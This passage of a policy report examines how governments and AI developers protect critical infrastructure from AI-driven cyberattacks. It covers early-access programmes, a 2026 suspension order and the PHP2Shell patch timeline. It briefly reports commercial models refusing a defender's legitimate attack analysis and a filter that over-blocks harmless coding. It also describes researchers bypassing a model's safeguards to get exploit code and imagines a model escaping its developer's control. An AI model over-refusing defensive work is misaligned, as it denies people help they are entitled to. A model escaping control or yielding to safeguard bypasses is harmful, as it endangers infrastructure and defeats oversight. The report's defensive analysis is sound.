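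Governments can collect better evidence this time. Before starting a repair programme, an agency could put decoy systems online, some with the flaw and some without, and record how often attackers break into each kind. If attackers ignored both for a year, that would be a reason to spend less. If they repeatedly broke into the flawed decoys, ministers could show what the repairs had probably prevented.

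### Who should decide

Covid-19 also exposed a weakness in how Britain assigns responsibility for risks. Each risk has a lead department, which for the pandemic was the health department. Witnesses told the House of Lords committee that some other departments had done almost no planning, and that the Cabinet Office lacked a strong enough unit to bring the evidence together for ministers. An AI model that can attack water, power and hospitals at once would create the same problem, because each sector has a different lead department.

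Britain merged its long-term resilience and crisis-response teams into a single Cabinet Office directorate in 2025. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, no organisation has the job of working out what the whole government needs for an AI crisis. They recommend choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance.

In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes a standing US council. Every week, technical leaders from the AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what to do now if it were true. Their classified assessment would go to one senior White House official who could order more tests or an emergency response. Easterly says this would need no new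 agency or law.

CNAS prefers a working group of government agencies, led jointly by the White House's science office and the National Security Council. The group would report regularly to Congress, and officials would prepare contingency plans so they could act quickly.

Easterly's council would hear about new capabilities sooner, because the AI companies would sit on it. Those companies would also have an interest in playing down problems with their own models, so they should supply evidence and leave the decision to the official. Neither proposal gives infrastructure operators a permanent seat. Without them, a council could correctly identify a danger but allow two weeks for a repair that takes six months. A few engineers from water utilities, power companies and hospitals could tell it what is feasible.

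The official in charge also needs a deadline. If the council reports a serious danger, the official could have 72 hours to act, reject the advice in writing or name the evidence that would change the decision. It would then be harder to do nothing by default, because the official would have to record that choice.

### Rehearsing the decision

Exercises show whether these arrangements work, but they help only if someone acts on the results. In 2016, Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. One recommendation was to write down what each organisation would do in a real pandemic. The House of Lords committee concluded that the government had apparently not done this properly before Covid-19, and that confusion over decisions hampered the early response.

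Britain has since held Exercise PEGASUS, its largest pandemic exercise, which involved national and local government, businesses and charities. The exercise's early findings shaped a strategy published in March 2026. In the same year, the government reviewed all 23 of its emergency response capabilities in the National Capabilities Assessment, and for the first time a dedicated team was assigned to challenge the results.

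The Cabinet Office says it is addressing the weaknesses the assessment found. But the assessment is internal, so outsiders cannot easily check how serious the weaknesses were or whether officials have fixed them. It also measures readiness against the government's existing worst-case scenarios, so an AI crisis unlike any of them could expose gaps the assessment missed.

A useful AI exercise would therefore include a surprise. Officials might begin with a report that criminals are using a downloaded model against water companies. Halfway through, they would learn that the attacks come from a model that an AI company lost control of during a test, so searching for criminals would no longer help. The company would have to explain how to stop the model, and operators would have to disconnect real equipment at a few sites where it was safe to do so. CNAS recommends regular exercises with companies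 so that the people who would respond know one another beforehand.

Exercise organisers should record how long it takes to reach the right official, give a lawful order and get confirmation from the last operator. They should also run some exercises with a false warning to see whether officials can reverse an order quickly. A second exercise a few months later would show whether the response had become faster.

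## Giving infrastructure defenders early access to AI models

An AI model that finds software flaws can help engineers repair them or criminals exploit them, so it matters who gets the model first. Differential access means giving trusted defenders a powerful model earlier, or with fewer restrictions, than everyone else. This protects a water company, for example, only if someone fixes the company's weaknesses before attackers get an equally capable model.

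*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) urges governments to encourage early-access schemes, and cites a framework published in 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Its premise is that AI companies often restrict a capability because criminals might misuse it, without asking which defenders could use it safely. If a hostile state then steals or builds a similar model, the defenders have had no chance to prepare.

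### Forms of access and types of defender

The framework describes three forms of access, for models of increasing risk:

- Promote Access. The developer makes the model widely available and encourages defenders to use it, for instance with subsidies.
- Manage Access. The developer gives different users different versions. The maker of an operating system might get a model with almost no safeguards. A small security company might be able to prove that a flaw is exploitable but not plan an attack on a named target.
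- Deny by Default. Only a few carefully vetted defenders get the model. Its owner can still help others by running test attacks on their systems and giving them the results.

To choose between these, a developer scores the model on each cyber skill, from 0 for no ability to 6 for the ability of a well-resourced state, and goes by the highest score. It then rates possible recipients on how critical they are and how mature, meaning how well they protect themselves and how easily they could adopt the model. Three types of defender have priority:

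- Keystone defenders are both critical and mature. They include Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and government cyber agencies.
- Low-maturity critical actors provide essential services but lack the staff or systems to use advanced AI. Many power and water operators belong here.
- Force multipliers, such as independent security researchers, are less critical themselves but can find flaws that affect everyone.

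Low-maturity critical actors are the hardest to help. Keystone defenders have commercial reasons to adopt AI anyway, whereas a power company may have decades-old control equipment, strict rules about changing it and no staff who understand AI. Under the framework, help would reach these operators through the equipment makers and specialist security companies that already serve them.

It also suggests starting with misconfigurations, which are mistakes in how a system is set up. It compares five major attacks or campaigns against infrastructure. Three required no major software flaw, and the other two combined flaws with misconfigurations. In the 2021 attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline, for example, the remote login lacked a second identity check, which a model that only searched software for flaws would have missed.

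### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. AISI soon found that the model could complete a long simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners that could use the model for defence. They were seven large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

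Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

In the weeks before the launch, Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system used in firewalls, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it.

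Anthropic published details of some flaws that developers had already repaired. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash. Once a repair is available, Anthropic can release the details, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the company knew about the flaw in April.

By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. It then extended the project to about 150 more organisations based in more than 15 countries. These included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, which the first group had largely lacked.

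#### Agencies without access

American agencies got access unevenly. Two weeks after the launch, Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview but CISA did not have it, although Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do. The Treasury, the lead department for the financial sector, was still negotiating access, while JPMorganChase had been a partner from the first day.

CISA would normally take a leading role in working out how a new model could help infrastructure operators, as Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) points out. But it had lost more than a third of its staff, and the president had proposed further cuts. A power company that asked CISA for advice in April would have been consulting an agency that had never used Mythos. From the start, a differential access programme should include the agencies that advise operators.

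### Programmes for essential services

OpenAI has a comparable programme called Daybreak. On 3 September 2026, the company committed $1 billion to Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, which covers subsidised access to its models, training and technical support. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026), the American part is for water systems, electricity providers, local governments, regional banks and other essential services. OpenAI is also working with more than 35 technology and security providers to build its models into their products.

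Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the $1 billion as credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants defenders to use within six months. A water company that takes five months to approve a new supplier would have one month left to use them. The credit also cannot pay for a new pump controller or an engineer to install it.

Daybreak has two levels of access for government defenders. OpenAI approves every verified government body for Daybreak Blue, its advanced access for defenders, at half price. Those that want to research new flaws, confirm that a flaw is exploitable or run test attacks can request Daybreak Red at the standard price.

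Anthropic started its own infrastructure programme on 8 October. CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the programme combines Claude models and Anthropic engineers with the expertise of outside companies. These include Dragos and Nozomi Networks, which specialise in industrial security, and Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers. This is the route that the 2025 framework recommended for low-maturity operators. Anthropic is starting with a small group of infrastructure providers to learn what works, and has offered models and technical support to more than half of US states.

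| Programme | Who can benefit | Main difficulty for a small water company |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | About 50 organisations at first, then about 150 more | Anthropic chose organisations whose software affects very large numbers of people |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, September 2026 | Essential services, local governments and others | The company needs someone who can use the model and act on the results |
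| Anthropic's infrastructure programme, October 2026 | A small first group of providers, working with security companies | Few operators can join at first |

Anthropic has also offered state, local, tribal and territorial governments up to $15 million in credits, StateScoop reports. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each. If every recipient got that amount, the credits would reach only 150 governments.

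### Choosing defenders and setting the terms

#### Who qualifies and who selects them

Anthropic estimated that, for most of its Glasswing partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a town's water company could never affect that many, but an attack on the company that makes its pump controllers might.

Suppose 400 water companies use the same controller. If its maker uses an AI model to find a flaw and 60 per cent of the companies install the repair in time, 240 are safer. Giving the model directly to 20 water companies would protect at most 20 from that flaw. But the maker cannot see whether a company has left a default password on its controller, so a government needs to help both the shared supplier and the individual sites.

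Developers and governments have both chosen who gets early access. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners. In June 2026, the US government approved the partners that could preview OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Under Executive Order 14409, developers and officials select trusted partners together.

OpenAI's rule for government bodies is more predictable, because a public water authority can know in advance that it qualifies for Blue. Anthropic moved in a similar direction in October, when it opened a programme that security teams can apply to, with three levels of access. A ministry could improve on both by giving developers a list of critical operators and their main suppliers. Developers would then check each organisation's security.

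#### What security they need

New Glasswing partners must meet Anthropic's security requirements before they get access. The 2025 framework's minimum standard includes moderately good security, experience of handling incidents, no history of malicious behaviour and a way to monitor how staff use the model.

Such requirements exclude many of the operators that need help most. A security company that meets the requirements can run the model for an operator, such as a water company, and share the findings. The operator then doesn't need an account that an intruder could steal. The developer could also offer a limited version that checks settings and explains suspicious activity but cannot write attack code.

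#### How long the lead lasts

The framework suggests a standard early-access period, such as 90 days for major software developers to search their own products for flaws. That may be long enough to find the flaws, but many operators will need longer to install the fixes.

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of Mythos Preview's class within six to 12 months. Five months later, on 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos Preview's successor in AISI's tests.

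Glasswing's first partners had about seven months of early access before that date, and the June group had five. An operator that joined Daybreak on the day of the September announcement had two months, and one that joined Anthropic's infrastructure programme in October had less than four weeks. The organisations that most needed time therefore had the shortest lead. Participants keep some of their lead because these programmes also offer newer models, but an operator that is still repairing the flaws from the first scan gains little from a better scan.

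### How a small water company could use a model

Imagine a water company with 30 employees and no security specialist. A regional team or security company could use a model on its behalf in five steps:

1. The company's engineers list their connected equipment and export copies of its settings and network records. The model works on the copies, because a test attack on a live controller could stop a pump.
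2. The model looks for outdated software, default passwords and unexpected connections to the internet.
3. The specialist removes false alarms and ranks the remaining problems by the harm they could cause.
4. An engineer makes the changes during planned maintenance, with staff ready to run the pumps by hand.
5. The specialist checks that the changes worked and that normal operation has not reopened a connection.

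If this takes a specialist two weeks per company, one person can help about 25 companies a year. Covering 400 companies would take 16 specialists a year, or 32 specialists six months. Cheaper AI would hardly change those numbers unless it also reduced the specialists' work. Axios notes that many infrastructure organisations need more people who understand the physical systems they are defending. A government that accepts free credits for its water companies should therefore pay for shared specialists at the same time.

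Operators also need a way to get help during an attack. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed an open letter on cyber defence. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the letter calls on frontier AI companies to give defenders their most capable response models during major incidents. Hugging Face lacked such access in July, when commercial models refused to help it analyse the attack.

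### Objections to early access

One objection is that private companies decide who is protected. Anthropic did not need a regulator's approval to include JPMorganChase and leave out other banks. But somebody has to choose if an immediate public release would also help attackers. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might be best placed to run this work in the long term. Until one exists, developers could publish their selection criteria and let a rejected operator ask a regulator to review the decision.

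Large companies also benefit first, as Glasswing's list of partners shows. Smaller organisations gain too when Microsoft repairs Windows or volunteers repair Linux, which is a good reason to start with widely used software. But a hospital doesn't benefit if its old scanner can't accept the update. Security companies with early access may also gain an advantage over competitors. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will eventually need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing included only about 200 by June.

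Access can also leak to intruders, and the risk grows with the number of partners. If each partner independently has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of letting an intruder use its account, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 22 per cent with 50 partners and 63 per cent with 200.

A stolen account is less serious than stolen model weights, because Glasswing partners use the model through online services and Anthropic can cut off an account that is used to attack others. But Anthropic cannot retrieve a list of unrepaired flaws that an intruder has copied from a partner. Partners should therefore guard the model's findings as carefully as their passwords and delete reports they no longer need.

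### The June 2026 suspension order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to trusted Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone, including the American defenders who had access to Mythos 5.

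The government feared that hostile actors could get around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could do the same. More than 100 security researchers objected that the ban hampered defensive work, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

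Acting quickly was defensible if officials could not yet tell how much the bypass would unlock. Including Mythos 5 in the order is harder to justify, because the report was about Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos 5's users were vetted partners who already had a less restricted model. An order limited to Fable 5 would have let those defenders keep their strongest tool.

On 26 June, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Anthropic was still arranging access for its remaining domestic and foreign partners when the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The next day, it announced that access to both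 models was back.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which makes defenders' work harder. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and faster reports of serious bypasses.

It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The scale is based on how much ability a bypass adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to discover. An agreed scale could let officials respond to a minor bypass without shutting down a whole model.

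### Depending on a foreign supplier

Even a friendly country can lose access overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that the order had no published criteria and initially no exemptions for allies, and that customers generally had no contractual remedy. Attackers can still use open-weight models or misuse ordinary commercial accounts, so a country could face AI-assisted attacks while its own defenders are cut off.

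Building a rival frontier model is unrealistic for most countries, because the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI. Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Yet its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts of power, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

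Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend several partial protections:

- Governments should negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies.
- Critical organisations should use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback.
- The country should store that model's weights itself and have enough computers to run it. They estimate the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.
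- Operators should regularly practise switching to the fallback.

The advice about two producing countries is hard to apply to infrastructure because the choice is, in practice, between the United States and China, and many governments would not want a power company to send its network records to a Chinese service. Running a downloaded Chinese model on domestic computers would keep the records in the country, but the model's safeguards may be weak and its developer may not publish the next version.

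The fallback has become more useful since they assessed it using tests of Kimi K3, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is much better at cyber tasks.

Guarantees between governments may not be enough to reassure a dependent country. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States, partly because Washington could deny access to GPS in a crisis. AI suppliers can also choose to help foreign governments, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it offered Ukraine access to Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. But an American order could interrupt such an arrangement, as one interrupted Anthropic's.

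The June order may prove exceptional, since most users regained access within three weeks, but Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse powers they have tried once. Even so, they expect that basic security would protect a country with limited resources more today than training its own model would, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings.

The harm from a suspension depends on what the operator was using the model for. A water company that checks its settings once a month could wait 19 days with little harm, but a hospital in the middle of an attack could not. Emergency responders should therefore be the first to get a tested fallback.

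## Fixing software flaws before attackers use them

Defenders with early access to a powerful AI model can find more software flaws without making their systems safer. A hospital or water company becomes safer only when someone writes a repair, known as a patch, and the operator installs it. In 2026, AI made finding flaws much faster, but writing and installing patches still depended heavily on small teams.

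### From discovery to installation

A flaw in widely used software normally goes through six steps, and each can lose time:

1. Discovery. A researcher or an AI model finds a possible flaw, which may have been in the software for years.
2. Verification. Someone reproduces the problem and works out what an attacker could gain from it. False reports take up much of this time.
3. Private report. The finder tells the software's maintainers, the people who look after its code, but not the public. The report may then wait in a queue.
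4. Patch. The maintainers write a repair and check that it doesn't break anything else. If every possible repair has serious drawbacks, they may argue about it for months.
5. Publication. The maintainers release the patch and describe the flaw under a CVE number, a standard public identifier. Companies that build the software into their own products may need more time to release their versions.
6. Installation. Each operator finds out whether it uses the software, tests the patch and installs it. A plant that runs day and night may have to wait for planned maintenance, and some equipment cannot accept a patch at all.

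Verifying security reports takes a lot of work, as the security team for the programming language PHP has found. According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), the team published 15 CVEs between 1 July and mid-October and closed 106 other reports because they were duplicates, didn't describe a vulnerability or couldn't be reproduced. AI tools have made reports much easier to write, but the team takes as long to rule out a false report as to confirm a real one.

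The team also uses AI, OpenAI's Daybreak Red, to help check whether a claimed attack works and spot reports that share a cause, but a person makes every decision. PHP also issues its own CVE numbers. Projects that rely on the code-hosting site GitHub for theirs can wait weeks because GitHub's review queue has grown long.

### What attackers can learn from a patch

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the program's code before and after the patch to see what changed. Maintainers cannot avoid this, because they have to release the patch for operators to install it. Once the patch is published, any operator that has not installed it is in more danger than before.

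AI makes this worse by helping attackers quickly turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack. Maintainers therefore often agree on an embargo, during which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret until the patch is ready. Meanwhile, selected companies can prepare other defences. For example, a security company can write a filter that blocks malicious traffic before it reaches a website, which gives some protection to customers who patch late.

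*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a standard process that OpenAI has proposed for handling serious flaws in widely used software. The maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and build a patch, using AI models to look for ways around the patch. They then tell the companies that need a head start, and after them governments and a wider group of operators. After publication, they help operators install the patch.

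Under this plan, the maintainers choose which organisations to tell before publication. They consider what part an organisation plays in protecting others, how long it needs to act and whether it can handle sensitive information. Telling more organisations means more are ready on the day of publication, but it also makes a leak more likely. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators for advice on how to balance the two.

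### The backlog in 2026

By mid-November 2026, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, a share that has barely changed. The number of exploited flaws has therefore roughly doubled too, and operators have more urgent patches to install.

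Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year, and that the company credits language models for the volume. Microsoft bundles the fixes, so operators don't have to install each one separately. But an engineer who spent ten minutes checking how each of 1,400 flaws affected a power company's systems would need almost six working weeks.

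Many flaws have no patch yet. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found, including through Project Glasswing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4 per cent of the total were therefore marked as fixed. The true rate may be higher, since some reports were probably recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger did not yet list as fixed.

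#### A queue that keeps growing

Suppose maintainers receive 500 reports of serious flaws each month and can fix 300. After a year, they will have a backlog of 2,400. If they work in order of arrival, a flaw reported then will wait eight months. Open-weight models typically take four to seven months to match the cyber abilities of the best closed ones, so criminals might be able to find the flaw before maintainers fix it.

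If attackers would eventually exploit 1.4 per cent of these flaws, 84 of the year's 6,000 reports describe dangerous flaws. The table shows how many of those 84 flaws the maintainers would fix under different policies.

| Policy | Flaws fixed in a year | Dangerous flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Fix 300 a month in order of arrival | 3,600 | 50 |
| Find twice as many flaws, but fix them at the same rate | 3,600 | 50 |
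| Fix 400 a month in order of arrival | 4,800 | 67 |
| Fix 300 a month, ranked so that nine in ten dangerous flaws come first | 3,600 | 76 |

Finding more flaws does not help here, because the maintainers are already too busy to repair more. Ranking flaws well helps more than increasing repairs by a third. Searching is still worthwhile, since attackers will look for flaws whether or not defenders do, but funding for searches should come with funding for repairs.

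Ranking flaws is hardest when one looks serious but nobody knows how to exploit it. A maintainer might reasonably give it low priority, and a better AI model might then make an attack practical, as happened with PHP.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Researchers gave the name PHP2Shell to two flaws that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. The flaws became public in October 2026, but one of them had a much longer history:

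- 2024: During PHP's first external security audit in years, a developer found early signs of one flaw. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that nobody had yet found a practical attack. The Foundation pays some of PHP's developers.
- 30 July 2026: The security company Calif began auditing PHP through an OpenAI programme for open-source software.
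- 11 August: Calif reported a working attack based on the problem from 2024. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that Calif had used the model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day.
- 24 August and 18 September: The security company Wiz, and then OpenAI again, reported further ways to attack PHP.
- 17 October: Someone tried to exploit PHP2Shell, the earliest attempt reported by Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.
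- 20 October: The flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online. PHP's developers announced a critical release for the next day, as Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, reported.
- 21 October: The developers published the patch at 13:40 UTC, according to a joint statement from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) cites. American agencies and Britain's NCSC issued warnings the same day. Large numbers of attack attempts soon followed.
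- 22 October: The internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded, Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported.
- 27 October: Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, described the first confirmed success, against a decoy system run by the AI company Perplexity.
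- 29 October: Federal agencies reached CISA's deadline for installing the patch, which Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) had reported two days earlier.

#### How AI changed the danger

A person noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024, and researchers later used AI to prove that it was dangerous. In *PHP2Shell*, the Wiz team (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) says that building an attack was at the edge of what human researchers could practically do. With frontier models, the team could adapt working attacks to several applications in hours. Wiz estimates that one researcher did in a week what would once have taken an expert team months. Wiz sells security services and so benefits from such claims, but Calif and OpenAI found the same problem independently.

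Maintainers should reconsider old, low-priority flaws whenever a much better AI model appears, because a "no known attack" note can go out of date even if the software hasn't changed.

AI also helped test the patch, but not perfectly. Tzadik and colleagues wrote on 21 October that the patch removed every variant of the problem. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that four weeks later, PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws, one of which involved an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that someone had disclosed a further flaw two days after the October patch, before a fix was ready. Operators that installed the October patch promptly still had to patch again in November.

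#### Who heard early, and how the secret leaked

Several large companies knew about the flaws before the public did. Amazon, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and others prepared protections for customers who could not patch immediately. Software distributors received the patch in advance so they could package it. OpenAI and its partners also involved CISA, two White House bodies (the Super Intelligence Force and the Office of the National Cyber Director) and partners in other countries.

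Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls the process in some ways a model of cooperation that broke down at the last moment. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day but could not publish immediately because the patch was still being prepared for distribution, work that relied partly on a volunteer, Ondřej Surý.

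Early on 21 October, the software company Chainguard gave its customers the patch before the agreed time. The PHP Foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports are not credible.

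The attempt on 17 October gives Lorenc's concern some support. But releasing the patch to one company's customers protected only them and put everyone else at greater risk. PHP's developers had reserved the right to publish early if they saw evidence of attacks. A company with such evidence should give it to the maintainers and press them to release the patch to everyone.

#### What the advance notice achieved

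PHP's developers, a small group of volunteers and contractors, had 71 days between Calif's report and the patch. They used that time to repair a central part of the language while breaking as few as possible of the many programs that depend on it. The interval also allowed technology companies to build filters and governments to give specific advice on the day of publication.

Operators gained much less. Most had about a day's notice that a critical patch was coming, and no details. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether they had installed it. Finding out whether they ran PHP can be difficult because many products contain it but aren't advertised as doing so.

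Operators could have identified their systems that used PHP earlier, without being told about the flaw. In September, a government could have asked every critical operator to list the systems that used any of 20 common web technologies, including PHP. The request would have revealed little about where the flaw was, and operators could reuse the list in the next emergency.

Many systems may stay vulnerable for years. Greig reports that 5.1 million internet addresses were running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. These systems were visible online but not confirmed to be vulnerable. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get a patch. Their owners would need to rely on filters or move to a newer version of PHP, which may stop an old website from working.

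OpenAI has asked whether governments or operators should use a flaw to get into and patch systems that they own or have permission to manage but can no longer log in to. This might be sensible for an ordinary website, but on a computer that controls pumps, an unexpected change could interrupt the water supply, so engineers would have to be at the site.

The longest avoidable delay came before the 71 days began. At least 19 months passed between the first signs in 2024 and Calif's report. PHP's security team had considered several repairs, but each had drawbacks, and the team decided by consensus. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" caused by the decision process and a lack of resources. The team has since started changing its rules so that a majority can decide.

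Earlier funding might have shortened this delay. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body, paid for the 2024 audit that led to the discovery, but PHP still had too few experienced developers to fix the problem. A government that pays for an audit of software its infrastructure uses should set aside money for the repairs at the same time.

#### Whether governments overreacted

On 21 October, Finland's government took all its public-facing internet services offline as a precaution. Claims Journal's *US Urges Fix for Widely Used Software After Critical Alerts* (2026) also reports disruption at more than 100 Dutch municipalities, provinces and water boards that used the same software supplier. Some Japanese banks went offline as well.

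People began to criticise the warnings when serious harm did not follow at once. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, found the flaws harder to exploit than expected. Even after researchers confirmed successful attacks, SC Media UK ran the headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or mass hysteria.

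But some attacks succeeded. The security company GreyNoise had seen at least six by 29 October (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked attacker who used AI and took control of 25 servers. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that attackers also obtained password data from a European government body.

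The flaws endangered selected targets, but nobody has shown that they caused the widespread damage many people feared. The filters, patches and shutdowns may have prevented some of that damage, and the difficulty of the attack probably prevented some too. Comparing decoys with and without filters could help separate these effects. Investigators may also take months to discover quiet break-ins by spies.

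Whether a shutdown was reasonable depends on the service. In an invented example, taking a council's website offline for a day costs £5,000, and a break-in would cost £500,000. The shutdown is worth the money if it has more than a 1 per cent chance of preventing a break-in. For a bank that would lose £5 million by closing its online services and £50 million in a break-in, the chance must be above 10 per cent. Millions of failed attempts do not show that the chance is that high in either case, because one attacker can send thousands of them automatically. Operators should make this calculation for their main services before the next emergency.

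### Gold Eagle

The United States has tried to organise this work nationally through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that grew out of Executive Order 14409. According to Stanciuc (2026), it is meant to collect reports of flaws from government and industry, use AI to rank them, and coordinate repairs across critical infrastructure. When Gold Eagle launched on 14 July 2026, the White House promised to handle flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before".

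The coordination group's government members include the White House, the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. They work with open-source software groups and infrastructure companies. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that leading AI developers also take part, including some that publish open-source models. The government did not name the infrastructure companies, so a hospital cannot tell from the announcement whether anyone represents hospitals.

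Gold Eagle could save maintainers a lot of work. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported problems to PHP that had the same root cause, and a shared system could group such reports before they reach a small team. It could also show maintainers which flaws affect power or water companies, which a volunteer in another country is unlikely to know.

In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme, Gold Eagle, could help organisations decide what to patch first. Their assessment is fair, because ranking a flaw does not produce a patch, and maintainers still need time to write one that works. Funding is also a problem, since agencies were told under the order to use existing money. A central list of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to a hostile state.

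There is too little public information to judge the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. The PHP case was the obvious early test. Zorz's account of the response mentions CISA and two White House bodies but not Gold Eagle. Some of those agencies belong to the clearinghouse, so they may have used it without reporting it.

The government could show whether the clearinghouse is working by publishing the typical time from report to patch and from patch to installation in each sector. Publishing these figures would not reveal any unrepaired flaw. If patches were taking months to write, more money should go to maintainers. Hospitals that were taking months to install patches would need engineers to do that work more than they would need another list of flaws.

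## Starting early on protections that take years

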